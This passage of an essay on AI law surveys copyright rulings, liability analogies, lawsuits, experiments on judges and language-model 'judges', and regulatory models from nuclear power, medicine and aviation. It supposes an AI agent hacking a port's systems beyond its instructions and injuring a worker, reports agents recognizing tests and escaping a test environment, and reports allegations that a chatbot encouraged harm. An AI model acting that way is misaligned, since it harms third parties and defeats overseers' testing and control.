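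An appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's comparison in that case, because the parties settled. He also held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated books, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. In March 2026 the court received a *Proposed Order Granting Final Approval* (2026) for the settlement.

More capable systems would strengthen both judges' arguments. A superintelligent system might learn from a single reading, as a person does, which would make it more like the student in Alsup's comparison. It might also write a novel to order for every reader, which could make the market dilution Chhabria feared almost complete.

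### *Ross*: the first ruling on appeal

On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. It was the first American appeals court to decide whether training an AI system was fair use, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross Intelligence had built a search engine that returned passages from court opinions in response to legal questions, without generating new text.

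Ross paid for about 25,000 memos to train its AI legal search tool. Each memo had a legal question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. The memo writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw database. The trial court found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, thought in 2023 that the copying might be fair use, but in 2025 he held that it was not. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026) reports that he considered the questions "hard under existing precedent".

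The appeals court agreed with his second decision. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the court looked at the finished product instead. Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the copying was "minimally transformative, at best".

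The court also rejected Ross's comparisons with earlier technology cases:

- Google could scan whole libraries because its search tool did not replace reading and might even sell books. Ross wanted to replace Westlaw.
- Software companies could copy code when they had to do so to make programs work together. Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions, but headnotes were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote.

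Ross had a more recent precedent on its side. In April 2026 the same appeals court favored UpCodes, a website that republished copyrighted technical standards because building codes had made them part of the law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* points out that the standards body had failed to prove that UpCodes took its market. Thomson Reuters had better evidence, since some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross.

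The result depended on how broadly the court described the purpose of the copying. Under a narrow description, Ross's purpose was to teach a program to recognize a good answer, which is not what Westlaw sells. The court chose the broader purpose of helping people find law. Judges would face the same choice with a chatbot trained on novels. One could say that the developer wanted to learn patterns of language, and another that it wanted to give people stories to read.

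*Ross* and *Bartz* can both be good law. In *Bartz*, Alsup distinguished the trial ruling in *Ross* because Ross's search engine was not generative and competed directly with Westlaw. The appeals court's decision in *Ross* does not bind judges in California, but according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to come up in other AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the decision as a warning to developers, while Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), thinks the court did fair use a disservice.

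Judges still disagree about whether the loss of a potential market for AI training data counts as market harm. Bibas counted it, but Chhabria refused to. If an owner can always claim the fee it would have charged for the disputed use, every unpaid use causes harm. But refusing to count such fees is harder to defend when companies regularly buy licenses for training.

### London and Munich: does a model contain copies?

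In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a trained model contains copies of the works used to train it.

Getty Images accused Stability AI of using its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" under the 1988 statute could be intangible. But she found that the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, so the model was not an infringing copy. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over watermarks.

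GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them largely word for word in response to simple requests. A Munich court held that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this was a form of copying, even though the text existed only as probabilities across the models' parameters. German law lets companies copy works to analyze them, but the court did not think this exception covered models that retained the works. It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output.

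In effect, the London court treated the model as something that had learned from the pictures without keeping them, and the Munich court treated the model in its case as a recording. The difference came partly from the evidence. Getty did not claim that the weights stored its photographs, while GEMA could show the lyrics on a screen. Both rulings were open to appeal.

Whether the models stored the books mattered less in *Bartz*. Alsup assumed that they contained compressed copies and still ruled for Anthropic on training. He could do so because American fair use is a flexible defense with no close equivalent in Britain or Germany.

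### When an AI agent causes the harm

The copyright cases concern what developers did. If an AI agent causes harm on its own initiative, the comparison a court chooses affects who pays and what the victim must prove. For example, a shipping firm might rent an AI agent to book space for its vessels. The agent might then break into a port's computers to get an earlier slot, though nobody at the firm or the developer told it to, and cause a crane to drop a container on a worker.

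The worker could sue either company for negligence, but would have to show what that company did carelessly. Each comparison in the table would change what the worker has to show.

| Comparison | Who would pay | What the worker would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | The developer, and sometimes the seller | A defect that caused the injury; for a design defect in many states, also that a safer design was practical |
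| Employee | The shipping firm | The agent committed a legal wrong while doing the firm's work |
| Wild animal | Its keeper | It caused an injury of the kind that makes such animals dangerous |
| Domestic animal | Its keeper | The keeper knew or should have known that this one was unusually dangerous |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Whoever carries on the activity | The activity is uncommon and highly risky even with reasonable care, and that risk caused the injury |

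Treating AI as a product puts the cost of harm on the company best able to correct the fault. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, though the judge in *Garcia* let product claims over a chatbot app proceed. In the European Union, a 2024 directive settled the question by defining software as a product. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It also lets judges presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. An American worker without that presumption may need experts and access to the developer's records to prove a defect.

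Treating the agent as an employee gives the worker a strong case against the shipping firm, because an employer cannot escape vicarious liability by choosing and supervising its employees carefully. Breaking into the port's computers served the firm's business, so it fell within the course of employment. But the rule applies only if the employee committed a wrong, and software is not a person who can commit one. The firm might also argue that the developer was an independent contractor. English law would not ordinarily have held Rylands liable for the carelessness of such a contractor.

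A court can sometimes avoid the comparison. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

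If a court compares AI agents to animals, the result depends on whether they are more like tigers or dogs. If they are like dogs, earlier incidents matter, because a company that knows its agents have broken into other systems can hardly claim that the next break-in was unforeseeable. It is less clear who the keeper is, since the shipping firm gives the agent its tasks but the developer can change or withdraw the model.

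The rule on abnormally dangerous activities developed from *Rylands*, and courts apply it to activities such as blasting. Using an everyday AI agent would probably not qualify, because the rule excludes activities in common use. Training an exceptionally powerful system is a better candidate, since few companies do it. But as a technology spreads, the rule becomes harder to apply to it, even if the technology is no safer.

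Several of these comparisons would fail if the agent had only delayed the port's ships. Strict liability for products and dangerous activities generally covers injuries and property damage, but not purely financial losses. A hacked company might recover nothing under either theory, however much business it lost.

The older cases also point to different defendants. Cardozo's reasoning supports holding the developer liable, because it could foresee danger to people who never bought from it. Blackburn's applies more naturally to the shipping firm, which used something risky for its own purposes, though the developer also released it for profit. A court could hold both liable and let them divide the cost. Since January 2026, defendants in California that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

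### *Mobley*: the software company as agent

*Mobley v. Workday* shows that the agent comparison can apply to a software company as well as its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

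American discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents. Workday argued that it only supplied tools to employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the traditional hiring task of rejecting candidates to Workday. She saw no reason to treat software decisions differently from human ones, and warned that doing so "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age discrimination claim.

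The agent in this ruling is Workday, a company with money and lawyers, not its software. Mobley also does not have to attribute intent to the software, because he relies on disparate impact, a rule under which a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. He still needs evidence of that effect, and both of Lin's rulings came before any trial.

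The comparison works because the statutes mention agents and people already did the job of rejecting applicants. It would be less useful against a system that invented a new way of choosing workers, unless a judge described the old job broadly enough to include the new method.

### Suits over safety claims and over development itself

Some plaintiffs avoid asking what kind of actor an AI system is. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

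The claim about safety promises compares OpenAI to any seller that misleads its customers. A state can try to prove it from advertisements, test results and internal messages, without showing what the model intended. This is probably the easiest of these theories to apply to a superintelligent system, since people would still be making the promises. It would be of little use against a developer that openly warns of the danger.

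In the California suit, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups go further and seek an order to stop the development of the most advanced models. Damages claims usually follow an injury, but a judge can sometimes issue an order to prevent one. The groups must therefore persuade the judge that the developers' present conduct is unlawful, and they compare the developers to other businesses that break the law to compete.

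A judge who agreed with them would also have to choose a remedy. In *Causby* the planes kept flying and the government paid. Chhabria likewise expected that developers who lost on fair use would usually pay for licenses and continue training. Payment works when money can compensate for the harm and the defendant can afford to pay. Anthropic's warning about uninsurable catastrophes is therefore a reason to consider stopping an activity before it causes harm.

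## Experiments on how people use precedent and comparison

Judges Alsup and Chhabria each wrote about whether training a language model is like teaching schoolchildren, but readers can't tell from their opinions whether the comparison affected how they ruled. Experiments can test such effects more directly. Researchers give many people the same case, randomly vary one element, such as the precedent, and see whether the decisions change.

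### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The tribunal's statute made it a crime to aid and abet war crimes but did not define aiding and abetting, so the judges had to decide what the term meant. They could consult briefs from both sides, the agreed facts, the trial judgment, the statute and one earlier decision.

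Spamann and Klöhn gave some judges a precedent that supported the conviction and gave others one that weakly supported overturning it. They also varied the defendant, who was either a conciliatory Croat who regretted the war or a hateful Serbian nationalist. His attitudes had no legal bearing on whether he had committed the crime.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's character.

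This is good evidence that a judge's stated reasons can differ from what influenced the decision, but weaker evidence about the size of either effect. Only about eight of the 32 judges decided each of the four versions of the case, and small studies that find a large effect often overstate it. The precedent that favored the defendant was also easy to discount. Its definition of aiding and abetting would have cleared him, but the earlier court had not discussed the definition at length or needed it to decide its own case, so an experienced judge could properly treat it as *obiter dictum*.

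### Judges in seven countries

*Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020), published a year later as *Judges in the Lab*, extended the experiment to Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India. Including the Americans, 299 judges took part. Outside the United States, the researchers added a much stronger precedent for the defendant. This precedent was a disguised version of the tribunal's actual decision in the same case, and it overturned the conviction on identical facts.

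The stronger precedent also made little difference. Judges who read it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who read the precedent against the defendant. If precedent had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The gap between the two defendants was nine points, and chance would produce one at least that large about one time in seventeen.

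The judges also chose a prison sentence after reading instructions that gave 10, 25 or 40 years as an example. The example had no legal significance, but judges who saw a higher number tended to impose a longer sentence. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it was the clearest effect in the study.

The results do not rule out an effect of precedent. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, extended to a fourfold difference in the odds of upholding the conviction. A difference that large could mean that judges uphold 86 percent of convictions after reading one precedent and 60 percent after reading the other, which would matter a great deal to defendants, although Spamann and colleagues call this upper limit small.

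The computer recorded which documents the judges had on their screens. They usually began with the facts and the briefs, glanced at the statute, and later spent longer reading the precedent. Common-law judges did not use the documents in a distinctly different way from civil-law judges, and precedent did not affect their decisions more. Every Indian judge who read the precedent with identical facts upheld the conviction anyway.

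China was the exception. Its Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions other than its official "Guiding Cases", of which it had issued 92 by the end of 2017. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) analyzed the decisions of 48 Chinese judges separately. Of those who read the strong precedent, 60 percent overturned the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 percent of those who read the other two. The judges spent about three times as long on the precedent as on the statute, but only 29 percent mentioned it in their reasons.

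Written reasons were therefore misleading in both countries. American judges discussed a precedent that had no detectable effect on them, while most Chinese judges did not mention one that apparently affected them. The Chinese result deserves some caution, because looking at seven countries separately makes it more likely that one will show a striking difference by chance. Fewer judges also received the strong precedent than received the others. Still, the difference was large and in the direction one would expect from the law.

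### A car accident across state lines

Domestic judges rarely hear appeals about war crimes, so Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide an ordinary car accident case. The accident had connections to Kansas and Nebraska, and the judges had to decide which state's law applied.

The answer depended on the law of the state where the judge supposedly sat. Klerman and Spamann had some judges apply a fixed rule and others a flexible standard, which left more room for judgment, and they also varied how sympathetic the parties were. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered.

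The weak effect of law appeared again in a familiar kind of case, but the effect of sympathy was undetectable. That effect had been very large among the 32 American judges and smaller among the 299. The cases differed, and a war criminal probably arouses stronger feelings than a driver, but the first estimate was probably too high.

### What a simulated appeal leaves out

In the war crimes experiment, participants acted as judges on the court that had issued the precedent. A court can usually depart from its own decisions, so the result does not show that lower courts ignore higher courts' clear holdings. Spamann and colleagues point to *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), in which the Supreme Court recognized a right to same-sex marriage. American courts then followed it, including courts that had previously ruled the other way. The experiments also do not conflict with Tokson's finding that hundreds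 of lower courts used the factors in *Carpenter*.

When precedents are weak or conflict, a finding that they had no effect is hard to interpret. A judge may have ignored the precedent, or may have read it carefully and found the trial court's view more convincing. The tribunal's own judges disagreed about the legal question. The precedent against the defendant was a long rejection of the ruling in his favor, and the researchers had edited it to conceal that ruling's existence. Upholding the conviction after reading either decision was therefore not necessarily a legal mistake.

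The experiments also mainly measured which side won. A precedent might lead a judge to write a narrower ruling for the same side, and the ruling's scope could matter more to later courts than who won. Each participant read only one earlier decision, so the studies cannot show how a long line of cases affects judges. Participants also decided alone and anonymously, with no colleagues to persuade and no higher court that could reverse them.

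The set-up of the seven-country study was more realistic than in most research on judges, which often uses a short case summary and does not ask for reasons. Participants took 35 minutes on average and mostly wrote as judges do. Four expressed reservations about deciding such a serious case so quickly.

Spamann and colleagues think their results support the suspicion that precedent has little effect on the decision when a legal question is new, however prominent it is in the opinion. *Obergefell* cited more than 100 precedents, none directly on point, and they say lower courts are often in the same position when an issue is new. The first court to hear a dispute over a superintelligent system would also be in that position.

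The experiment supports that conclusion only indirectly, because it did not test distant precedents. If a precedent with identical facts hardly affects how judges rule, a distant one might affect them even less. But the judges already knew criminal law and may have had firm views about what makes someone an accomplice. A judge with no view about superintelligent systems might rely more heavily on whatever earlier case a lawyer offers.

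### Law students and language models

Judges are hard to recruit, so researchers often study students instead. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared 91 students from elite American law schools with 31 federal judges in the war crimes case. The students followed the precedent rather than their sympathies, while the judges did the reverse. Experiments on students are therefore a poor guide to how judges use precedent.

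In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. They call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules and disregards everything else.

Posner and Saran tried to change GPT-4o's approach by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to take sympathy into account. The model still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that they had Anthropic's Claude write and then edited. They think experienced judges are better at judging than students, so they count GPT-4o's resemblance to students against it. They believe human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result.

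That argument assumes that the judges' sympathy reflected good judgment, but it is hard to see why it would in this case. A man's later regret about the war does not change whether he helped others commit war crimes, and a judge who wanted to consider that regret could have done so when sentencing him. The benchmark also comes from only 31 judges, and the effect of sympathy was much smaller in the larger study.

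Posner and Saran later gave AI models the car accident case. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they report that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, whether they applied the rule or the standard. The human judges were less consistent and, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, sometimes made factual or legal mistakes. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledge that a judge who applies a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows.

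Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested three models on six short cases in which the legal rule conflicted with a fair result. They collected about 50,000 decisions and compared the models with laypeople, lawyers and judges. The humans balanced the rules against fairness, but the models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice.

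Katz and Zamir's results differ from those of *Judge AI* in two ways. Asking the models to consider sympathy or predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid, so the models' formalism depends partly on the instructions. Precedents also had little effect on the models but did affect the humans. This second difference may arise because the precedent in the war crimes appeal gave meaning to a term the statute left undefined, while Katz and Zamir's cases already had a rule to follow. The effect of precedent on the humans in their study is also a reason not to generalize too far from the war crimes appeal.

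Researchers disagree about whether such models could serve as judges. Kolt cites Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) against Posner and Saran's two papers. Consistency on one question also does not show that a model is reliable in general. The car accident case had an answer the researchers could check, but when no precedent fits, a model might consistently choose a bad comparison.

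In a lecture in April 2026, Posner suggested that models behave like formalists because they learn from the "official story" of law, the reasoning that judges publish. The 2016 experiment fits this explanation, because sympathy affected the judges' decisions but never appeared in their reasons, which are what a model would learn from. Posner also objected that a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its decisions, but the experiment raised the same problem for human judges.

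### Politics, expertise and similarity

The strong precedent in the war crimes experiment obviously resembled the new case, but lawyers arguing about a new technology usually disagree about whether an earlier case is similar. Braman and Nelson (2007), in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?*, proposed that people's political attitudes influence their legal judgments by changing how similar an earlier case seems. For example, someone who wants an employee to win a discrimination suit might see the suit as more similar to a case that another employee won.

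Braman and Nelson predicted that this bias would be strongest when two cases are moderately similar, because people have little room to disagree about cases that are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common. Their two experiments involved discrimination disputes, and participants read mock newspaper articles. The participants were undergraduates in the first experiment and both undergraduates and law students in the second.

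Comparisons between a superintelligent system and a corporation, an employee or an animal fall in this middle range, where Braman and Nelson expect attitudes to matter most. A judge who distrusts AI companies could sincerely think a tiger is a better comparison than an employee. But Braman and Nelson's participants were students, and students and judges responded to precedent in opposite ways in the war crimes case. Finding out whether long practice weakens or strengthens the bias would take an experiment with judges.

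Expertise may also change which similarities people see, as Schauer and Spellman argue in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*. Two lawyers may therefore compare an AI agent to different things without either hiding a political preference. One who has spent years on defective products may look first for a design fault, while one who has worked on employment cases may first ask who gave the agent its instructions.

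The judges followed the precedent less than the students did, which does not clearly support this account. If legal experience made people better at recognizing which precedents apply, one might expect judges to follow the precedent more. Experience may instead have taught the judges when a precedent is weak enough to set aside. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving both groups precedents of different strength and asking how similar each is to the new case before asking who should win.

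### Metaphors for crime and for AI

A comparison can also influence people who never treat it as a legal argument. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky studied metaphors for crime. According to *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), people who thought of crime as a virus infecting their city felt more empathy for offenders than people who thought of it as a beast preying on the city. Describing crime as a virus also led people to favor rehabilitation over punishment.

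The crime research was about the public's views on policy, so it does not show that a metaphor would change a judge's ruling. In court, the other side would attack the metaphor and offer another, and the judge would have to give reasons. These safeguards may weaken the effect, but they do not necessarily remove it, since the judges in the war crimes case also had briefs from both sides and had to give reasons.

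Cheng and colleagues studied which metaphors Americans use for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked nearly 13,000 people, about 1,000 in each of twelve months, to complete the sentence "AI is like...". After removing unusable answers, including some that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, they sorted the rest into twenty common metaphors, among them a tool, a brain, a thief and a god.

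Scores for how human-like the metaphors made AI seem rose by 34 percent over the period, and scores for warmth rose by 41 percent. Women, older people and people of color were more likely to describe AI in human terms. People who called AI a thief trusted it less and were less willing to use it. Together, the metaphors and their scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust.

A survey like this cannot show that the metaphors caused the attitudes. Someone whose drawings a company used without permission may call AI a thief because they already distrust it. The answers also predate the AI agent incidents of 2026, which may have changed how people describe the technology. For courts, the survey is most relevant to juries, because jurors already have comparisons like these in mind when a trial begins.

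A more direct test could use the case of the worker injured by a crane after a shipping firm's AI agent broke into the port's computers. Researchers would give four groups of judges the same facts and law but vary the worker's brief, which would compare the agent to a defective product, an employee or a wild animal, or make no comparison. If all four groups held the same company liable equally often, the comparison would have had little effect on who pays. If the groups differed, the researchers could repeat the test with an opposing brief that explains why the comparison fails, to see whether ordinary legal argument removes the effect.

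## Regulatory models borrowed from nuclear power, medicines and aviation

Legislators and officials also compare AI with older technologies, and they are freer than judges to choose the comparison. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that risky AI models should come out "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune (2026). Hassett was comparing AI models to medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves in the United States. This is a regulatory analogy, which takes one field's rules or institutions as a model for another.

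A regulatory analogy does not bind courts, and a legislature can copy only part of the system for regulating medicines. The analogy can supply a design for a new law, a warning from an old failure, or proof that a measure is possible. A design has to fit the new field closely, because people expect it to work there. It is less clear how similar the two fields must be for a warning to apply.

### Forty-three works on the nuclear comparison

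*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, and found others through their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear field. She left out works that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations.

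The 43 works deal with four problems:

- Early development. Several studies look at the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had built one.
- International security. One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which states hold back from a race to superintelligence because rivals could sabotage their computing centers.
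- International institutions. The favorite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
- Domestic safety rules. These works study how governments oversee reactors, often alongside aircraft, medicines and banks.

Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programs. The bomb's destructive power was clear after Hiroshima, but people still disagree about the risks of AI.

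Hatz accepts these differences but finds the comparison useful even without a close likeness. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, examples of failed approaches to avoid, and an easier way to discuss ambitious proposals. Her sample somewhat favors this conclusion, because researchers who thought the comparison useless would seldom study a nuclear case for lessons. The review shows how researchers use the comparison, but not whether any policy improved as a result.

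### The Baruch Plan as a test

In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international body control the raw materials for nuclear energy and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, and an arms race followed.

The plan shows that governments have seriously discussed giving up control of a decisive technology. That remains true however much AI differs from a bomb. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review cite this history to support international control of AI or its chips. But the plan never took effect, so it cannot prove that such control would work.

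The Baruch Plan's value as a warning depends on why it failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They conclude that rivals will reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in the review, blame Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Because there was only one Baruch Plan, nobody can test whether it would have succeeded without one of these causes.

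Boudreaux's warning applies to AI only if one country is well ahead and its rivals refuse to accept that. Hatz is therefore right that the warning does not require software to resemble uranium, but, like a legal analogy, it does require the cause of the old failure to be present in the new case.

Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Many conclude this about an "IAEA for AI", because inspectors could not monitor fast-changing software the way they monitor nuclear material. Here researchers use the nuclear case to identify questions, which they answer with facts about AI.

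### Reactors: licensing and countable material

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States must first describe the site and design to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analyze possible accidents, such as a loss of cooling water, and show that the plant could withstand them. If the commission is satisfied, it licenses the plant, keeps inspectors there and can order it to shut down. The company has to prove that the plant is safe enough, rather than the government having to prove that it is dangerous. Some researchers in Hatz's review want AI developers to bear the same burden of proof.

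Licensing works only if the regulator can find everyone who needs a license. This is fairly easy with nuclear material, because it is radioactive, few facilities can enrich it, and inspectors can weigh it. The IAEA compares a country's declared stocks with what its inspectors measure. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy has to be to matter.

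The closest equivalent to nuclear material in AI is the advanced chip. Few companies make these chips, and training a leading model takes a great many of them. One study in Hatz's review argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrated on hardware. Another notes that the comparison is limited because chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, and because releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear parallel.

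A superintelligent system would therefore meet the condition only in part. Inspectors could count the chips during training, but anyone who obtained the finished weights could copy them without using up any material. A threshold based on computing power also becomes outdated quickly. *AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) gives the example of American export limits on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, which were based on far too static a view of the technology. If better methods let a developer build a superintelligent system with fewer chips, inspectors might be monitoring the wrong sites.

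Accident analysis is a further problem. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor may release radiation, and a reactor cannot devise new ones, but a superintelligent system might find a way to cause harm that nobody had listed.

Nuclear law also makes a plant's operator responsible for compensating victims, usually caps the total, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. A similar scheme for AI would partly address Anthropic's warning about uninsurable catastrophes, because the state could pay the rest. But it would need an identifiable operator, and money would not help much if the damage were irreversible.

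### Medicines: staged trials and measurable outcomes

A new medicine reaches patients in steps, and more people take it at each one:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks permission to try it on people.
2. A first trial gives it to a few dozen volunteers to find a safe dose.
3. A second trial, with up to several hundred patients, looks for signs that it works.
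4. A third trial, often with thousands of patients, compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment.
5. The FDA weighs the benefits against the risks and approves the drug for a stated use. Doctors and companies continue to report side effects.

*Certified Safe* (2024) calls for serious consideration of a similar approval system for the most capable AI models, but only after regulators have prepared for it. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Most of these devices do one job, such as marking suspicious areas on a scan, and doctors can check how often they are right.

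Drug approval relies on outcomes that researchers can measure in a small group and expect to see again in a larger one. They track how many patients recover and use a comparison group to see what would have happened without the drug. But a general-purpose AI model has no single stated use, so if it passes a test of medical advice, that reveals little about what it will do with access to a bank account.

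A superintelligent system could also behave differently in a trial than after approval. AI agents, as Kolt warned, often recognize tests, whereas a pill has the same chemistry whether or not anyone is watching. Small trials protect the public only if a failure stays inside the trial. The alleged escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was like a drug in its first trial making people ill outside the clinic.

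AEI, a free-market think tank, objected to the White House idea, arguing that "AI models are not drugs" and questioning whether anyone can meaningfully assess a model's risks. The first point alone proves little, since every analogy compares different things. The second is much stronger, because approval would mean little if the tests could not detect the danger. But if nobody can assess the risks, that could also be a reason to delay a release.

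The order that followed Hassett's remark borrowed much less than he had suggested. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported on June 2 in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the review is voluntary and that officials cannot block a model. Regulators' power to refuse approval gives drug companies a reason to run expensive trials. The June order gave officials no such power over AI, whether or not American courts would uphold one.

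### Aircraft: certification and repeated failures

Aviation regulators certify the design of an airliner and then each aircraft built to it. After a serious accident, investigators independent of the regulator recover the flight recorders, look for the cause and recommend changes. The regulator can then order every airline that flies that type of aircraft to make the same repair.

This method depends on failures that resemble each other. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. Both times, software had pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a faulty reading. Regulators around the world grounded the model after the second crash, and Boeing changed the software before the aircraft returned to service. The investigations probably prevented further crashes, but only after these two had killed 346 people.

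Today's AI systems meet this condition rather well. Copies of one model share the same faults, as aircraft of one type do, so everyone who uses the model can learn from an incident at one company. But often there is no incident report. According to The Next Web, after an agent broke out of its test environment, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The European Commission's AI Office had also struggled to get access to some leading models.

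A law could fix that by requiring companies to report incidents immediately and to keep records for investigators. One study in Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report. The list should include near misses, because the aviation industry has learned a great deal from them.

Accident investigation is much less promising for a superintelligent system. It accepts some accidents in order to learn from them, but the first serious one with such a system might be too large to learn from. Investigators would also need records that the system could not alter, and a way to understand them. They could still learn from failures of weaker systems if the stronger one fails in similar ways.

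### The EU AI Act as product-safety law

The European Union built its AI law mainly on a fourth model, product safety. Under European product law, the maker of a toy or an elevator checks it against set requirements before selling it, sometimes with the help of an outside body. The AI Act of 2024 extends this approach to AI and sorts systems by use. It bans a few uses and requires checks before sale for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. Makers of some other systems, including chatbots, mainly have to ensure that people are told they are dealing with a machine.

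General-purpose models do not fit this scheme, because their developers cannot list every use in advance. The EU therefore added separate duties for these developers. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model could cause harm on a large scale, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. This threshold resembles the nuclear approach more than product safety law, because it depends on the amount of computation used in training rather than on how the model is used.

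Maas identifies two gaps in the product model. It misses risks that arise during development, and it handles harms to fundamental rights badly when they do not look like injuries to consumers. The first gap became the subject of a public dispute in 2026.

### The dispute over the research exemption
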